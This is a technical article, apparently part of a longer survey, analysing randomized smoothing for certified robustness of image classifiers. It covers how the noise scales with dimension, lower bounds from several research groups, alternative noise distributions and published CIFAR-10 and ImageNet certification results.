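The noise length varies widely across norms, but so does the length of the perturbations the noise protects against. The longest perturbation in the budget has l_2 norm ε·d^(1/2−1/p). Dividing the noise length by this gives √d/z, which doesn't depend on ε or p. At p_A = 0.9, the ratio is 43 for a CIFAR-10 image and 303 for an ImageNet input. At the sampling cap of z = 3.81, the ratios are 15 and 102.

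This gap also appears between random noise and the errors that an attack finds. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) shows an image that a network classifies correctly but gets wrong about 1.7% of the time when Gaussian noise of σ = 0.05 is added. An attack found an error 0.12 away from the clean image. Noise with this σ has a length of about 2.8 on an image with 3,072 coordinates and about 19 on one with 150,528. The half-space picture explains the short distance to the error, because a half-space that contains 1.7% of the noisy copies begins 0.05 × Φ⁻¹(0.983) ≈ 0.106 from the clean image, close to what the attack found.

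### Noise length and image length

An image with pixel values between 0 and 1 has an l_2 norm of at most √d, which only an all-white image reaches. This maximum is 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet. The noise has length σ√d, which is σ times the maximum, so when σ is above 1 the noise is longer than any valid image.

| l_∞ budget | d | Longest perturbation | Noise length at the cap | Noise length at p_A = 0.9 | Longest image |
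|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 3,072 | 0.43 | 6.3 | 19 | 55 |
| 2/255 | 150,528 | 3.04 | 310 | 920 | 388 |
| 8/255 | 3,072 | 1.74 | 25 | 75 | 55 |
| 8/255 | 150,528 | 12.2 | 1,240 | 3,700 | 388 |

The noise is 49 times as long for the larger image size as for the smaller, but the longest image is only 7 times as long. For a budget of 8/255 on ImageNet, the noise is more than nine times as long as any image, even if the base classifier has to be right on only 90% of noisy copies.

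Comparing the noise with the image's full norm understates how large the noise is relative to the image's content, because much of that norm may come from brightness alone. An all-white image, for example, has the largest possible norm but no content. Subtracting an image's average value from every coordinate leaves a vector with a norm of at most √d/2, the value for an image that is half black and half white. If the coordinates have a standard deviation of 0.25, this vector has a norm of 14 for CIFAR-10 and 97 for ImageNet. The noise for a budget of 8/255 at p_A = 0.9 is then about 5 times as long as this vector for CIFAR-10 and 38 times as long for ImageNet.

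### Why long noise need not hide the class

From a similar comparison, Blum and colleagues conclude that the required noise will eventually "dominate the useful information in the images" and make the smoothed classifier trivial. Zhao likewise warns that too much noise destroys class information. Noise can certainly do this, but we can't tell from the length of the noise vector when it happens.

This is because the length combines noise from d perpendicular directions, and a classifier need not use all of them. The noise along any one direction has standard deviation σ, regardless of d. If a classifier can isolate the direction in which two classes differ, the noise in the other d − 1 directions does not reduce its accuracy.

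A smoothed classifier can be far from trivial even when the noise is much longer than the image. Suppose a classifier must distinguish two ImageNet-sized images that differ by 0.1 in every coordinate, some up and some down, in a known pattern. Their difference has an l_2 norm of 0.1 × 388 = 38.8. Smoothing for an l_∞ budget of 8/255 at p_A = 0.9 uses σ = 9.5, so the noise is 95 times as long as this difference and more than nine times as long as any image. But if the classifier measures only the component along the difference, the two images give values 38.8 apart, and the noise in that component has a standard deviation of only 9.5. A threshold halfway between the values is 2.04 standard deviations from each, so the classifier is right on 97.9% of noisy copies. Its certified l_2 radius is 9.5 × 2.04 = 19.4, well above the 12.2 that the budget requires.

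Now let the two images differ by 0.5 in only 100 known coordinates. The norm of the difference is 5, about half of σ, and the best classifier is right on only 60% of noisy copies. The smoothing noise thus hides a difference that an adversary with a budget of 8/255 could not, since the adversary can change each coordinate by only 0.03. Noise chosen for an l_∞ budget is therefore most likely to hide small, sharp details, while patterns that extend over the whole image can survive. Concluding that the smoothed classifier becomes trivial also requires knowing the l_2 distance between the classes and how it changes with d.

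*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* reports that, for a trained network, the average of many misclassified noisy copies of an image was only 0.33 from the clean image, though each copy was much farther away. Averaging cancels the noise components that vary freely among the errors and keeps those that the errors share.

### Does the l_2 radius shrink with dimension?

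The Gaussian l_2 radius, σz, contains no d. Yet several papers describe a curse of dimensionality for l_2 as well, and they rely on a theorem about the length of the noise. Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021), in *Completing the Picture*, consider every continuous noise distribution that is symmetric about the origin. Let L be the length that the noise vector stays below with probability p_A/(1 − 5·10⁻⁷), which is barely more than p_A. They prove that the certified l_2 radius is less than

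5L/√d.

The proof constructs a base classifier that a perturbation of this size can fool. The classifier returns the top class only on part of a ball with a flat side, and the perturbation is perpendicular to that side. One way to carry out the argument is this:

1. *Cut a slice off a ball.* Take the ball of radius L around the input, which contains slightly more than a share p_A of the noisy copies. Choose a direction u and remove every point more than 5L/√d from the centre in that direction.
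2. *Show that the slice can be nearly empty.* In high dimension, the component of a fixed vector along a random direction is close to Gaussian. For a vector of length L its standard deviation is L/√d, so the cut is five standard deviations out. Fewer than 5·10⁻⁷ of random directions put the vector in the slice. Averaging over the noise, some direction u must leave at most this share of the ball's probability in the slice. The rest of the ball then has probability at least p_A.
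3. *Shift the input.* Let the classifier return the top class only on the rest of the ball, and move the input by 5L/√d along u. A noisy copy can now get the top class only if its noise points away from u or has no component along it. By symmetry, this happens at most half the time, so the top class loses its majority.

The 1/√d in the bound is easy to misread, because L also depends on d. For Gaussian noise, the length is close to σ√d with a standard deviation of 0.71σ, so L ≈ σ(√d + 0.71z). The bound becomes

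5σ(1 + 0.71z/√d),

which approaches 5σ as d grows. At p_A = 0.999 it is 5.20σ for CIFAR-10 and 5.03σ for ImageNet, while the exact radius is 3.09σ for both. At p_A = 0.9 the bound is still about 5σ, four times the exact radius. Wu and colleagues also derive a second bound, which uses a radius fitted to the individual image, and evaluate it on 100 CIFAR-10 images. They report that on real data the certified radii come close to their bounds.

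The theorem does limit the radius as a fraction of the noise length. For Gaussian noise, this fraction is z/√d, the inverse of the ratio computed above. Wu and colleagues show that no continuous, symmetric noise can raise it much beyond 5/√d if we measure the length by L.

The extension to p > 2 requires noise that is equally likely to point in every direction. The same l_2 bound then holds for every direction of attack, including a perturbation that changes every coordinate by the same amount. The l_p norm of such a perturbation is smaller than its l_2 norm by a factor of d^(1/2−1/p), so dividing the l_2 bound by this factor shows that the certified l_p radius is below 5L/d^(1−1/p). With L ≈ σ√d, this is about 5σ/d^(1/2−1/p), which is the Gaussian scaling law with 5 in place of z.

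Wu and colleagues illustrate the l_2 bound by plotting it for Gaussian noise with σ = 1/√d and p_A = 0.999. With this σ, the noise vector has a length of about 1 for every image size. The table compares this σ with a fixed σ of 0.5 at the same p_A.

| Held fixed | d | σ | Noise length | Exact l_2 radius | Bound of Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise length | 3,072 | 0.018 | 1 | 0.056 | 0.094 |
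| Noise length | 150,528 | 0.0026 | 1 | 0.0080 | 0.013 |
| Noise per coordinate | 3,072 | 0.5 | 28 | 1.55 | 2.60 |
| Noise per coordinate | 150,528 | 0.5 | 194 | 1.55 | 2.51 |

The radius in the upper rows falls by a factor of seven because the noise in each coordinate falls by the same factor. On the ImageNet input, the noise in each coordinate falls to two thirds of one brightness level.

*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) states, without this condition, that the upper bound on the l_2 radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. Its comparison plot also sets σ = 1/√d, and its formula for the Gaussian radius, σΦ⁻¹(p_A), does not contain d. The paper's own method splits an image into two parts with m and n coordinates, and the paper describes the method's bound as falling at a rate of 1/√m + 1/√n. Substituting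 the length of Gaussian noise in each part turns that bound into about 7.1σ, whatever the sizes of the parts. The method may still certify larger radii, but not because its bound declines more slowly with dimension at fixed σ.

Xia and colleagues also cite Kumar and colleagues for the curse of dimensionality. Kumar and colleagues' limit, for noise drawn independently in each coordinate, is proportional to 1/d^(1/2−1/p), which is constant at p = 2. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023), a survey, correctly says that the l_2 radius does not depend on d. But its general formula for the l_p radius, O(min(1, d^(1/2−1/p))), has the wrong sign in the exponent, which should be 1/p − 1/2. As written, the formula would mean that the radius does not shrink as d grows for any p above 2.

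Whether to fix σ or the noise vector's length depends on how the inputs scale with the dimension d. If a system rescales every input to length 1, noise of constant σ grows longer relative to the input as d increases, so fixing the noise vector's length is the natural comparison. The l_2 radius then shrinks as 1/√d. But the norms of images with pixel values in [0,1] can grow as √d, so a constant σ keeps the noise in the same proportion to the largest possible image norm. Even at a constant σ, the radius can fall with dimension if the base classifier makes more errors on larger noisy images. Wu and colleagues note that training on noisy images can ease the limits in practice.

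## Would another noise distribution need less?

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions would give similarly natural guarantees for other norms. Researchers soon found that Laplace noise does so for l_1. For norms with p above 2, Blum and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues all published negative results in early 2020. The three groups agree on how the noise must grow with d, but their theorems rest on different assumptions and differ in how much the constant could still be improved.

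### A lower bound for every distribution

Blum and colleagues consider noise that protects every input with a score gap above γ, whatever the base classifier, against all perturbations with l_p norm up to ε, for p ≥ 2. The noise may have any distribution, and its coordinates may depend on each other. The proof goes as follows:

1. *The noise must overlap its shifted copy.* Suppose that for some allowed perturbation v, the TV between the noise and its shifted copy exceeds γ. Then a noisy copy of x falls in some region S with probability a, and a noisy copy of x + v does so with probability b, where a − b > γ. Take a two-class classifier that returns class 1 with probability 1 − b/2 inside S and ½ − b/2 outside it. At x, class 1 has total probability ½ + (a − b)/2, so the score gap is a − b, which is more than γ. At x + v, class 1 has probability exactly ½, and the tie can go to class 2. The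 noise has failed to protect x, so the TV must be at most γ for every allowed v.

2. *In one direction, the noise must spread out.* Let Y be the component of the noise along v, and let s be the l_2 norm of v. The perturbation turns Y into Y + s. The probability of being at or above a + s is larger for Y + s than for Y, and the difference is exactly the probability that Y lies between a and a + s. Every interval of width s therefore has probability at most γ. The noise needs about 1/γ such intervals to hold all its probability, so it cannot stay close to zero. Blum and colleagues derive E[Y²] ≥ (s²/200)·(1−γ)/γ².

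3. *This holds in many perpendicular directions.* The longest allowed perturbations are flat, so the proof needs perpendicular vectors with entries ±1. A doubling rule supplies them: each vector u in a set gives two vectors of twice the length, (u, u) and (u, −u). Starting from the single number 1, this produces d perpendicular vectors whenever d is a power of two. For other d, Blum and colleagues use the largest power of two below d and fill the remaining coordinates with zeros, which still gives at least d/2 vectors. By Pythagoras, the squared components along these directions add up, and

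 E‖η‖₂² ≥ (ε²·d^(2−2/p)/800)·(1−γ)/γ².

4. *Most coordinates must be noisy.* Dividing by d shows that at least one coordinate has a mean square of ε²·d^(1−2/p)/800 times (1−γ)/γ² or more. Remove the noisiest coordinate. The adversary could have left it alone anyway, so the remaining noise still satisfies the TV condition and the same bound applies with d − 1 in place of d. Repeating this until 1% of the coordinates are left shows that 99% of them have a mean square of order ε²·d^(1−2/p)·(1−γ)/γ².

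For l_∞, the variance must therefore grow in proportion to d and the standard deviation in proportion to √d, just as for Gaussian noise.

The 99% result has a weaker constant. When only d/100 coordinates remain, the l_∞ bound on the variance is a hundredth of its original value, and the bound on the standard deviation is a tenth.

### How much room does the bound leave?

Blum and colleagues did not try to optimise their constants, and their published bound is far below the amount of Gaussian noise needed. Two changes to the proof close most of the gap.

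The first concerns step 2. An interval from −ks/2 to ks/2 consists of k pieces of width s, so |Y| is at least ks/2 with probability at least 1 − kγ. Using this for every k, rather than for one well-chosen distance, gives

E[Y²] ≥ (s²/24)·(1−γ)(2−γ)/γ².

The second change replaces the perpendicular vectors in step 3 with an average over all 2^d sign patterns of the flat perturbation. The average squared component of a vector η along these directions is exactly ‖η‖₂²/d in every dimension, so nothing is lost when d is not a power of two. The root mean square of the noise per coordinate must then be at least

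(ε/γ)·d^(1/2−1/p)·√((1−γ)(2−γ)/24).

For small γ, this lower bound is 0.29·(ε/γ)·d^(1/2−1/p). Gaussian noise meets the same TV condition when the constant is 0.40 instead of 0.29. So for inputs with small score gaps, no distribution can meet the condition with a noise level more than 28% below the Gaussian's.

The table gives the noise per coordinate for an l_∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0.1 |
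|---|---|---|
| Lower bound of Blum and colleagues | 0.034 | 0.58 |
| Lower bound with the two changes | 0.22 | 4.6 |
| Gaussian noise with TV at most γ | 0.68 | 6.9 |

For large gaps the bound is still loose, because the factor 1 − γ shrinks to zero.

A bound on the mean square leaves one loophole. Noise that is almost always tiny and very rarely enormous could have a large mean square and a short typical length. Lemma C.1 of Blum and colleagues closes it with a bound on the expected length itself:

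E‖η‖₂ ≥ (ε·d^(1−1/p)/24)·(1−γ)/γ.

The proof is the same except that it uses |Y| instead of Y². The length of the Gaussian noise vector grows at the same rate. The two changes above raise the constant from 1/24 to 1/4, while Gaussian noise needs about 0.4 when γ is small.

### Must the noise be heavy-tailed?

Blum and colleagues remark that if the noise has independent, identically distributed coordinates, each coordinate must have a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning one whose probability of large values falls more slowly than exponentially. This remark appears in both the preprint and the journal version, but their theorem does not support it.

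For a single coordinate ζ of the noise and some absolute constant C, the theorem gives

Pr(|ζ| > t) ≥ (Cε(1−γ)/(tγ))^(2p/(p−2)) for some t > Cε(1−γ)/γ.

A heavy-tailed distribution would have to satisfy an inequality like this for all large t. The theorem guarantees it for only one t, and a wide enough Gaussian meets that weaker requirement. In the CIFAR-10 example with γ = 0.1, the Gaussian has σ = 6.9. With C = 1/24, as in the proof, and t = σ, the left side (the Gaussian tail probability) is 0.32 and the right side is 0.000003. At t = 6σ the inequality fails, because the left side is 2 × 10⁻⁹ and the right side is 8 × 10⁻⁸. By Corollary B.3, the Gaussian can meet the TV condition even though it is light-tailed by the usual definitions.

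The scale of the noise must grow with d, even if the noise has heavy tails. If the noise in each coordinate were drawn independently from one distribution that stayed the same for every d, an l_∞ perturbation could still change the distribution of every coordinate slightly. As d grew, an observer could combine these small changes to detect the shift more and more reliably, so the TV would approach 1 whatever the tails looked like.

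### Independent noise

Kumar and colleagues limit the certified radius directly. Their Theorem 1 covers noise whose coordinates are independent draws from one continuous, symmetric distribution with variance σ². For such noise, no certificate based on the class probabilities alone can have an l_p radius larger than

(σ/(2√2·d^(1/2−1/p)))·(1/√(1−p_A) + 1/√p_B).

With two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A and the limit simplifies to σ/(d^(1/2−1/p)·√(2(1−p_A))). The proof needs only a classifier that adds up the coordinates:

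1. Let T be the sum of the d noise values. It is symmetric around zero and has variance dσ². Let the classifier return class A when the sum of the noisy input exceeds that of the clean input by at most t, with t chosen so that this happens with probability p_A.
2. Chebyshev's inequality bounds the probability of a large deviation by the variance. Half of that probability lies on each side, so 1 − p_A = Pr(T > t) ≤ dσ²/(2t²). Hence t is at most σ√d/√(2(1−p_A)).
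3. Add t/d to every coordinate of the input. The sum rises by t, and by symmetry class A now has probability one half.
4. This flat perturbation has l_p norm (t/d)·d^(1/p). Inserting the largest possible t gives the limit.

With more than two classes, the runner-up has its own threshold on the same sum, which produces the second term. Dividing the two-class limit by the Gaussian radius shows how much larger the radius could be with another distribution at the same σ and p_A.

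| p_A | Limit, times σ/d^(1/2−1/p) | Gaussian radius, in the same units | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.24 | 1.28 | 1.7-fold |
| 0.99 | 7.07 | 2.33 | 3.0-fold |
| 0.99993 (sampling cap) | 85 | 3.81 | 22-fold |

Most of this room is an artefact of Chebyshev's inequality, which allows for very unusual distributions. The sum of many independent draws is close to Gaussian whatever the shape of their distribution, so for a fixed shape and large d, t is close to zσ√d. The limit then becomes the Gaussian radius. For Laplace noise on a CIFAR-10 image, t differs from zσ√d by less than 0.1% even at the sampling cap. The sum would stay far from Gaussian only if the noise in each coordinate were nearly always small and very occasionally huge, with this pattern becoming more extreme as d grew. A classifier that ignored the outliers would then detect the perturbation more easily.

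Kumar and colleagues also prove a tighter limit for generalised Gaussian noise, which has a density proportional to exp(−|x/b|^q) in each coordinate. The exponent q = 1 gives Laplace noise, q = 2 gives Gaussian noise, and very large q gives nearly uniform noise. As long as 1 − p_A is not exponentially small in d, the certified l_p radius is at most a constant times

(σ/d^(1/2−1/p))·(√ln(1/(1−p_A)) + √ln(1/p_B)).

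For q ≥ 1, a standard exponential tail bound on the sum shows that the constant can be 1. As p_A approaches 1, the Gaussian factor z grows like √(2 ln(1/(1−p_A))), so the limit stays within a constant factor of the Gaussian radius. With two classes, the limit is 1.8 times the Gaussian radius at p_A = 0.99, and this ratio falls towards 1.4 as p_A approaches 1.

### Laplace and uniform noise

Yang and colleagues derived certified radii for many noise distributions. The next table uses their formulas to compare distributions, each scaled to have the same standard deviation σ per coordinate. The last two columns give the σ required for an l_∞ budget of 8/255 at p_A = 0.9.

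| Noise | l_1 radius at p_A = 0.9 | l_1 radius at p_A = 0.99 | l_∞ radius at p_A = 0.9 | σ for d = 3,072 | σ for d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.28σ | 2.33σ | 1.28σ/√d | 1.36 | 9.5 |
| Laplace | 1.14σ | 2.77σ | 0.91σ/√d | 1.9 | 13 |
| Uniform in an l_2 ball | 1.05σ | 1.32σ | 1.05σ/√d | 1.7 | 12 |
| Uniform in a cube | 1.39σ | 1.70σ | 1.77σ/d | 54 | 2,670 |

Against l_∞ perturbations, Laplace noise needs about 1.4 times the Gaussian σ. The worst-case classifier can count how many coordinates went up and how many went down, and because Laplace noise has a sharp peak at zero, even a small shift changes this count noticeably. A classifier that adds up the coordinates instead would do no better against Laplace noise than against Gaussian noise.

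Uniform noise in a cube does far worse, because its density drops abruptly to zero at the cube's faces. Let each coordinate of the noise be uniform between −λ and λ, so that σ = λ/√3, and let the adversary add c to every coordinate. Each coordinate of the shifted noise lands outside the original range with probability c/(2λ), and one such coordinate is enough to distinguish the shifted noise from the original. All d coordinates stay in range with probability (1 − c/(2λ))^d, and Blum and colleagues show that the TV is 1 minus this value. The TV stays bounded away from 1 only if c is at most about λ/d, so for an l_∞ budget, σ must grow in proportion to d. For general p, this perturbation has norm c·d^(1/p), so σ must grow as d^(1−1/p), in agreement with a theorem of Kumar and colleagues. Even for l_2, σ must grow as √d, whereas Gaussian noise does not need to grow with d.

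A higher vote share helps little, because the certified l_∞ radius for cube noise is only 2.4σ/d even if the base classifier never errs.

Kumar and colleagues prove a further limit on the certified radius, proportional to 1/d for every p, for noise that is uniform in an l_1 ball. They describe this as a worse dependence on dimension than the Gaussian one, but that comparison holds the ball's radius b fixed. In high dimension, each coordinate of the noise has a standard deviation σ of about √2·b/d, so the limit is a constant multiple of σ and is not evidence against this noise. Each coordinate also has nearly a Laplace distribution, and Yang and colleagues observe that distributions concentrated around the same surface have similar certified radii.

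### Does the shape of the noise affect the vote shares?

All these comparisons hold p_A fixed. A distribution that gives a smaller certified radius at the same p_A could still be better in practice if the base classifier made fewer errors under it. Kumar and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and found that p_A depends on the variance of the noise but hardly on its shape.

Yang and colleagues found an exception, also on CIFAR-10. They trained three kinds of network under Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise with equal variance. A fully connected network, which treats the image as an unstructured list of numbers, was equally accurate under all three. AlexNet, an early convolutional network, was much more accurate under uniform noise, and the advantage was larger still for the more modern Wide ResNet. Convolutional networks process small neighbourhoods of pixels, so Yang and colleagues suspected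 that the layout of the coordinates mattered. The advantage vanished when they rotated the noise in the 3,072-dimensional input space, which mixes the noise's coordinates but preserves its length, though part of the advantage remained when they rotated the images instead.

Uniform noise can benefit from this under l_1 but not under l_∞, where it needs about 40 times the Gaussian σ on CIFAR-10. The next table gives the share of test images certified correctly at three l_1 radii. Stability training penalises a network for giving different outputs on clean and noisy copies of an image.

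| Dataset and noise | l_1 radius 1 | l_1 radius 2 | l_1 radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Laplace | 39% | 16% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, uniform in a cube | 59% | 43% | 18% |
| CIFAR-10, uniform with stability training | 60% | 47% | 28% |
| ImageNet, Laplace | 40% | 26% | 14% |
| ImageNet, uniform in a cube | 49% | 42% | 25% |
| ImageNet, uniform with stability training | 55% | 48% | 39% |

The radius formula explains only part of the gain. At equal σ, uniform noise certifies a larger l_1 radius than Gaussian noise when p_A is below about 93%, and a smaller one above that. Uniform noise can never certify a radius above 1.73σ, so a radius of 4 requires a σ of at least 2.3. Yang and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the better accuracy of networks trained under uniform noise. They also tried a wider range of noise levels for uniform noise, with σ up to 3.5, compared with 1.5 for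 Laplace noise.

When the classifier gets an input right only slightly more than half the time (p_A near ½), the radius depends on the shape of the noise's surfaces of equal density. Yang and colleagues prove that the best shape is a Wulff crystal, the shape that gives a crystal the least surface energy. It is a cube for l_1 perturbations, which is why they tried one, and a sphere for l_2. The cube makes the l_1 radius of uniform noise here 38% larger than that of Gaussian noise.

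The Wulff crystal for l_∞ is a polytope too complicated to sample from easily, but a sphere gets closer to optimal as the dimension grows. Gaussian noise has spherical surfaces of equal density. In the l_∞ experiments on CIFAR-10, spherical distributions certified more images than cubical ones or those shaped like an l_1 ball. For l_2, other spherical distributions only matched the Gaussian.

### A limit that takes accuracy into account

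Large noise is not harmful in itself, so a lower bound on its size is only indirect evidence against smoothing. Yang and colleagues make this objection to the theorem of Blum and colleagues. Yang and colleagues' own theorem includes an accuracy requirement and also covers schemes that adapt the noise distribution to each input image.

They call a smoothing scheme useful if it meets two conditions:

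- *Robustness.* If a class has probability at least ½ + s at an input, it has probability at least ½ at every input within distance ε.
- *Accuracy.* For any two inputs at a distance of 1 or more, some base classifier gives a class whose probabilities at the two inputs differ by at least ℓ.

Both distances use the adversary's norm. The theorem states that there are universal constants c and K such that every useful scheme with s/ℓ < c has

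ε ≤ K·(s/ℓ)^(1/4)/C₂.

The number C₂ is the cotype-2 constant of the norm, a quantity from the theory of Banach spaces (vector spaces with a norm). It is the smallest C for which every finite list of vectors x₁, …, x_n satisfies

E‖±x₁ ± … ± x_n‖ ≥ (1/C)·√(‖x₁‖² + … + ‖x_n‖²),

where the signs are random. For l_2, C₂ does not depend on d. For l_∞, take the d vectors that each have a single entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere. Every signed sum has entries ±1 and so has l_∞ norm 1, but the square root on the right is √d. C₂ must therefore be at least √d. The same vectors give d^(1/2−1/p) for other p above 2, since the signed sum then has norm d^(1/p).

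The cotype-2 constant matters because a smoothing scheme assigns a probability distribution to each input. Robustness requires nearby inputs to have similar distributions, and accuracy requires distant inputs to have different ones. The total variation (TV) distance between distributions behaves like an l_1 norm, whose cotype-2 constant stays bounded as the dimension grows. A space with a large cotype-2 constant cannot fit into a space with a bounded one without severe distortion. Therefore ε can be at most of order min(1, d^(1/p−1/2)), and Gaussian noise reaches this order for every p.

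For p below 2, the certified radius therefore cannot grow with dimension. The l_1 results above are consistent with this. At radius 2, uniform noise certifies 43% of images on CIFAR-10 and 42% on ImageNet, even though ImageNet inputs are much larger.

The accuracy condition, which Yang and colleagues call very mild, is demanding for l_∞. Two images that differ in only one coordinate, 0 in one and 1 in the other, are at l_∞ distance 1, so the scheme must keep them distinguishable. An image classifier does not need this, because it can rely on patterns that extend over the whole image, which survive Gaussian noise much better. The theorem rules out smoothing that preserves every large single-pixel difference, but it does not show that the differences between real classes must disappear.

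The other condition, s/ℓ < c, restricts the theorem to inputs near the decision boundary. A vote share of 90% corresponds to s = 0.4, and ℓ cannot exceed 1, so the ratio is at least 0.4. The theorem gives no numerical value for c, so it is unclear whether it applies at that vote share. In their journal version, Blum and colleagues note that this result's dependence on anything other than d is unclear, whereas their own bound explicitly includes the score gap and the variance.

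### Has anyone improved the constant since 2024?

*Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing* (Shu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) is the most systematic attempt. It replaces the square in the Gaussian density with another exponent q, so that the density at distance r from the centre is proportional to exp(−(r/b)^q) for some scale b. Unlike the generalised Gaussian noise above, this noise is equally likely to point in every direction. At equal variance, all the exponents tested on real datasets gave almost the same certificates, and the formula for the radius converges to the Gaussian one as d increases. This is because, when d is much larger than q, the noise concentrates in a thin shell, as Gaussian noise does.

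Shu and colleagues report a gain for a second family, which multiplies the density by a negative power of r. Certified accuracy on ImageNet rises by up to 6.4 percentage points, but the gain requires a certificate that uses vote shares under two noise distributions.

Another line of work gives each coordinate its own noise level. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) derives certificates for such noise from those for isotropic noise. Gaussian smoothing with standard deviation σ_i in coordinate i certifies a perturbation v if √(Σ(v_i/σ_i)²) is below z. The paper's l_p radius is the isotropic radius multiplied by the smallest noise scale.

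Uneven noise cannot reduce the average variance needed for an l_p budget with p ≥ 2. A flat perturbation with entries ±c satisfies the condition only if Σ1/σ_i² is less than z²/c², and for a given average variance, this sum is smallest when all the σ_i are equal. Any benefit must therefore come from a higher p_A, which could result from weaker noise in the coordinates that the classifier relies on most. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* also motivates uneven noise by arguing that it can suit the different coordinates without distorting the input too much.

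Isotropic Gaussian noise remains the familiar choice for images. Zargarbashi and colleagues present it that way in November 2026, and for other distributions they refer to the method Yang and colleagues published in 2020.

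## How much accuracy does the noise cost?

For a given budget, the scaling law fixes the product σz, but z itself depends on σ. With more noise, the base classifier makes more mistakes, which lowers p_A and therefore z. As a result, doubling σ does not double the certified radius σz, which grows only as long as z shrinks more slowly than 1/σ.

### When more noise gains nothing

A two-class linear classifier computes w·x + b and decides by the sign, so its decision boundary is a flat surface. Let D be the l_2 distance from an image to that surface. Only the noise component perpendicular to the surface can carry a noisy copy across it, and this component has standard deviation σ. Therefore

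p_A = Φ(D/σ), so z = D/σ and σz = D.

Cohen and colleagues prove that doubling σ halves z and that the certified radius equals the distance to the boundary at every noise level. The table shows this for an image at distance 0.5. Its last column gives the typical radius that the standard procedure returns with 100,000 noisy copies.

| σ | p_A | z | Exact radius | Typical radius from samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
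| 0.12 | 99.998% | 4.17 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 97.7% | 2.00 | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 69.1% | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 52.0% | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.38 |

The sampling cap limits the certified radius at σ = 0.12, while at σ = 10 ordinary sampling error reduces it, because the large σ multiplies that error.

For a linear classifier, then, the scaling law is a condition on distance. Certifying an l_∞ budget of 8/255 on an ImageNet image requires σz to exceed 12.2. Since σz equals D, the image's distance to the decision boundary, no noise level can certify an image closer to the boundary than 12.2.

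More noise can do harm when the boundary is curved. Suppose class A occupies a strip of width 2 between two parallel surfaces, and the image lies in the middle, at distance 1 from each. A noisy copy stays in the strip with probability 2Φ(1/σ) − 1. The certified radius is 0.96 at σ = 0.25, 0.85 at σ = 0.5 and 0.48 at σ = 1. Above σ = 1.48, most copies land outside the strip, and the smoothed classifier misclassifies even the clean image. Clean accuracy falls this way when a class's region is narrow compared with the noise.

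Smoothing helps when the errors near an image are thin spikes that an attack can find but random noise rarely hits. The vote share then stays close to 1, and the smoothed classifier's certified radius can far exceed the distance to the base classifier's nearest error. Cohen and colleagues attacked ordinary networks with the same architectures as their base classifiers and found the smoothed classifiers substantially more robust.

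### The 2019 figures

Cohen and colleagues trained a separate network for each noise level, using a 110-layer residual network (ResNet-110) for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one for ImageNet. They certified the full CIFAR-10 test set and 500 ImageNet images. The tables give their results in l_2 and show the equivalent l_∞ budget (the l_2 radius divided by √d) in brackets.

CIFAR-10, share of test images certified correctly:

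| σ | Clean accuracy | 0.25 (1.2/255) | 0.5 (2.3/255) | 0.75 (3.5/255) | 1.0 (4.6/255) | 1.5 (6.9/255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 14% |

ImageNet:

| σ | Clean accuracy | 0.5 (0.33/255) | 1.0 (0.66/255) | 2.0 (1.3/255) | 3.0 (1.97/255) |
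|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% | 12% |

These networks behave roughly like the linear classifier. On CIFAR-10, 42% of images are certified at radius 0.5 with σ = 0.25. If z had stayed the same when σ doubled to 0.50, those images would have been certified at radius 1.0, but only 22% of images are. At radius 0.5, the two noise levels certify almost the same share, as they would with a linear classifier. On ImageNet, the share of images with a z of at least 2 falls from 49% at σ = 0.25 to 37% at 0.50 and 19% at 1.00.

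A larger σ therefore helps mainly at radii near and beyond the smaller σ's cap. At radii well below that cap, it certifies about as many images as the smaller σ or fewer, and it lowers clean accuracy in every case.

These results are modest in l_∞ terms. Certifying an l_∞ radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 requires an l_2 radius of 1.74, so at most 14% of images could be certified there. For comparison, a classifier that ignores its input and always answers "dog" is right on 10% of CIFAR-10 test images and keeps that accuracy at every radius. For this reason, *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) recommends reading certified accuracy together with clean accuracy. On ImageNet at σ = 1.00, 12% of images are certified at an l_∞ radius of 1.97/255, and the sampling cap of about 2.5/255 rules out anything near 8/255.

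### The CIFAR-10 test at 2/255

Blum and colleagues tested how well smoothing does on a small l_∞ budget when training aims directly at it. They adapted TRADES, a training method that penalises a network for changing its output under attack. For each training image they drew a noise vector with σ = 0.12 and minimised the sum of two terms:

- the classification error on the noisy image;
- six times the largest change in the network's output that a perturbation of l_2 norm up to 0.435 could cause when added to the same noisy image.

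Blum and colleagues used a ResNet-110, as in the earlier CIFAR-10 experiments, and searched for the worst perturbation with ten gradient steps. They reported 78.8% clean accuracy and 62.6% certified accuracy at a radius of 2/255.

The closest competitor was also a smoothed classifier, which Salman and colleagues had trained directly on the worst perturbations. It certified 60.8% with a clean accuracy of 82.1%. Five deterministic methods, which bound a network's output without sampling, certified between 45.9% and 54.0%, with clean accuracies between 61.1% and 72.0%. Blum and colleagues took the baseline figures from the original work and left out methods that used extra unlabelled images, ImageNet pretraining or ensembles.

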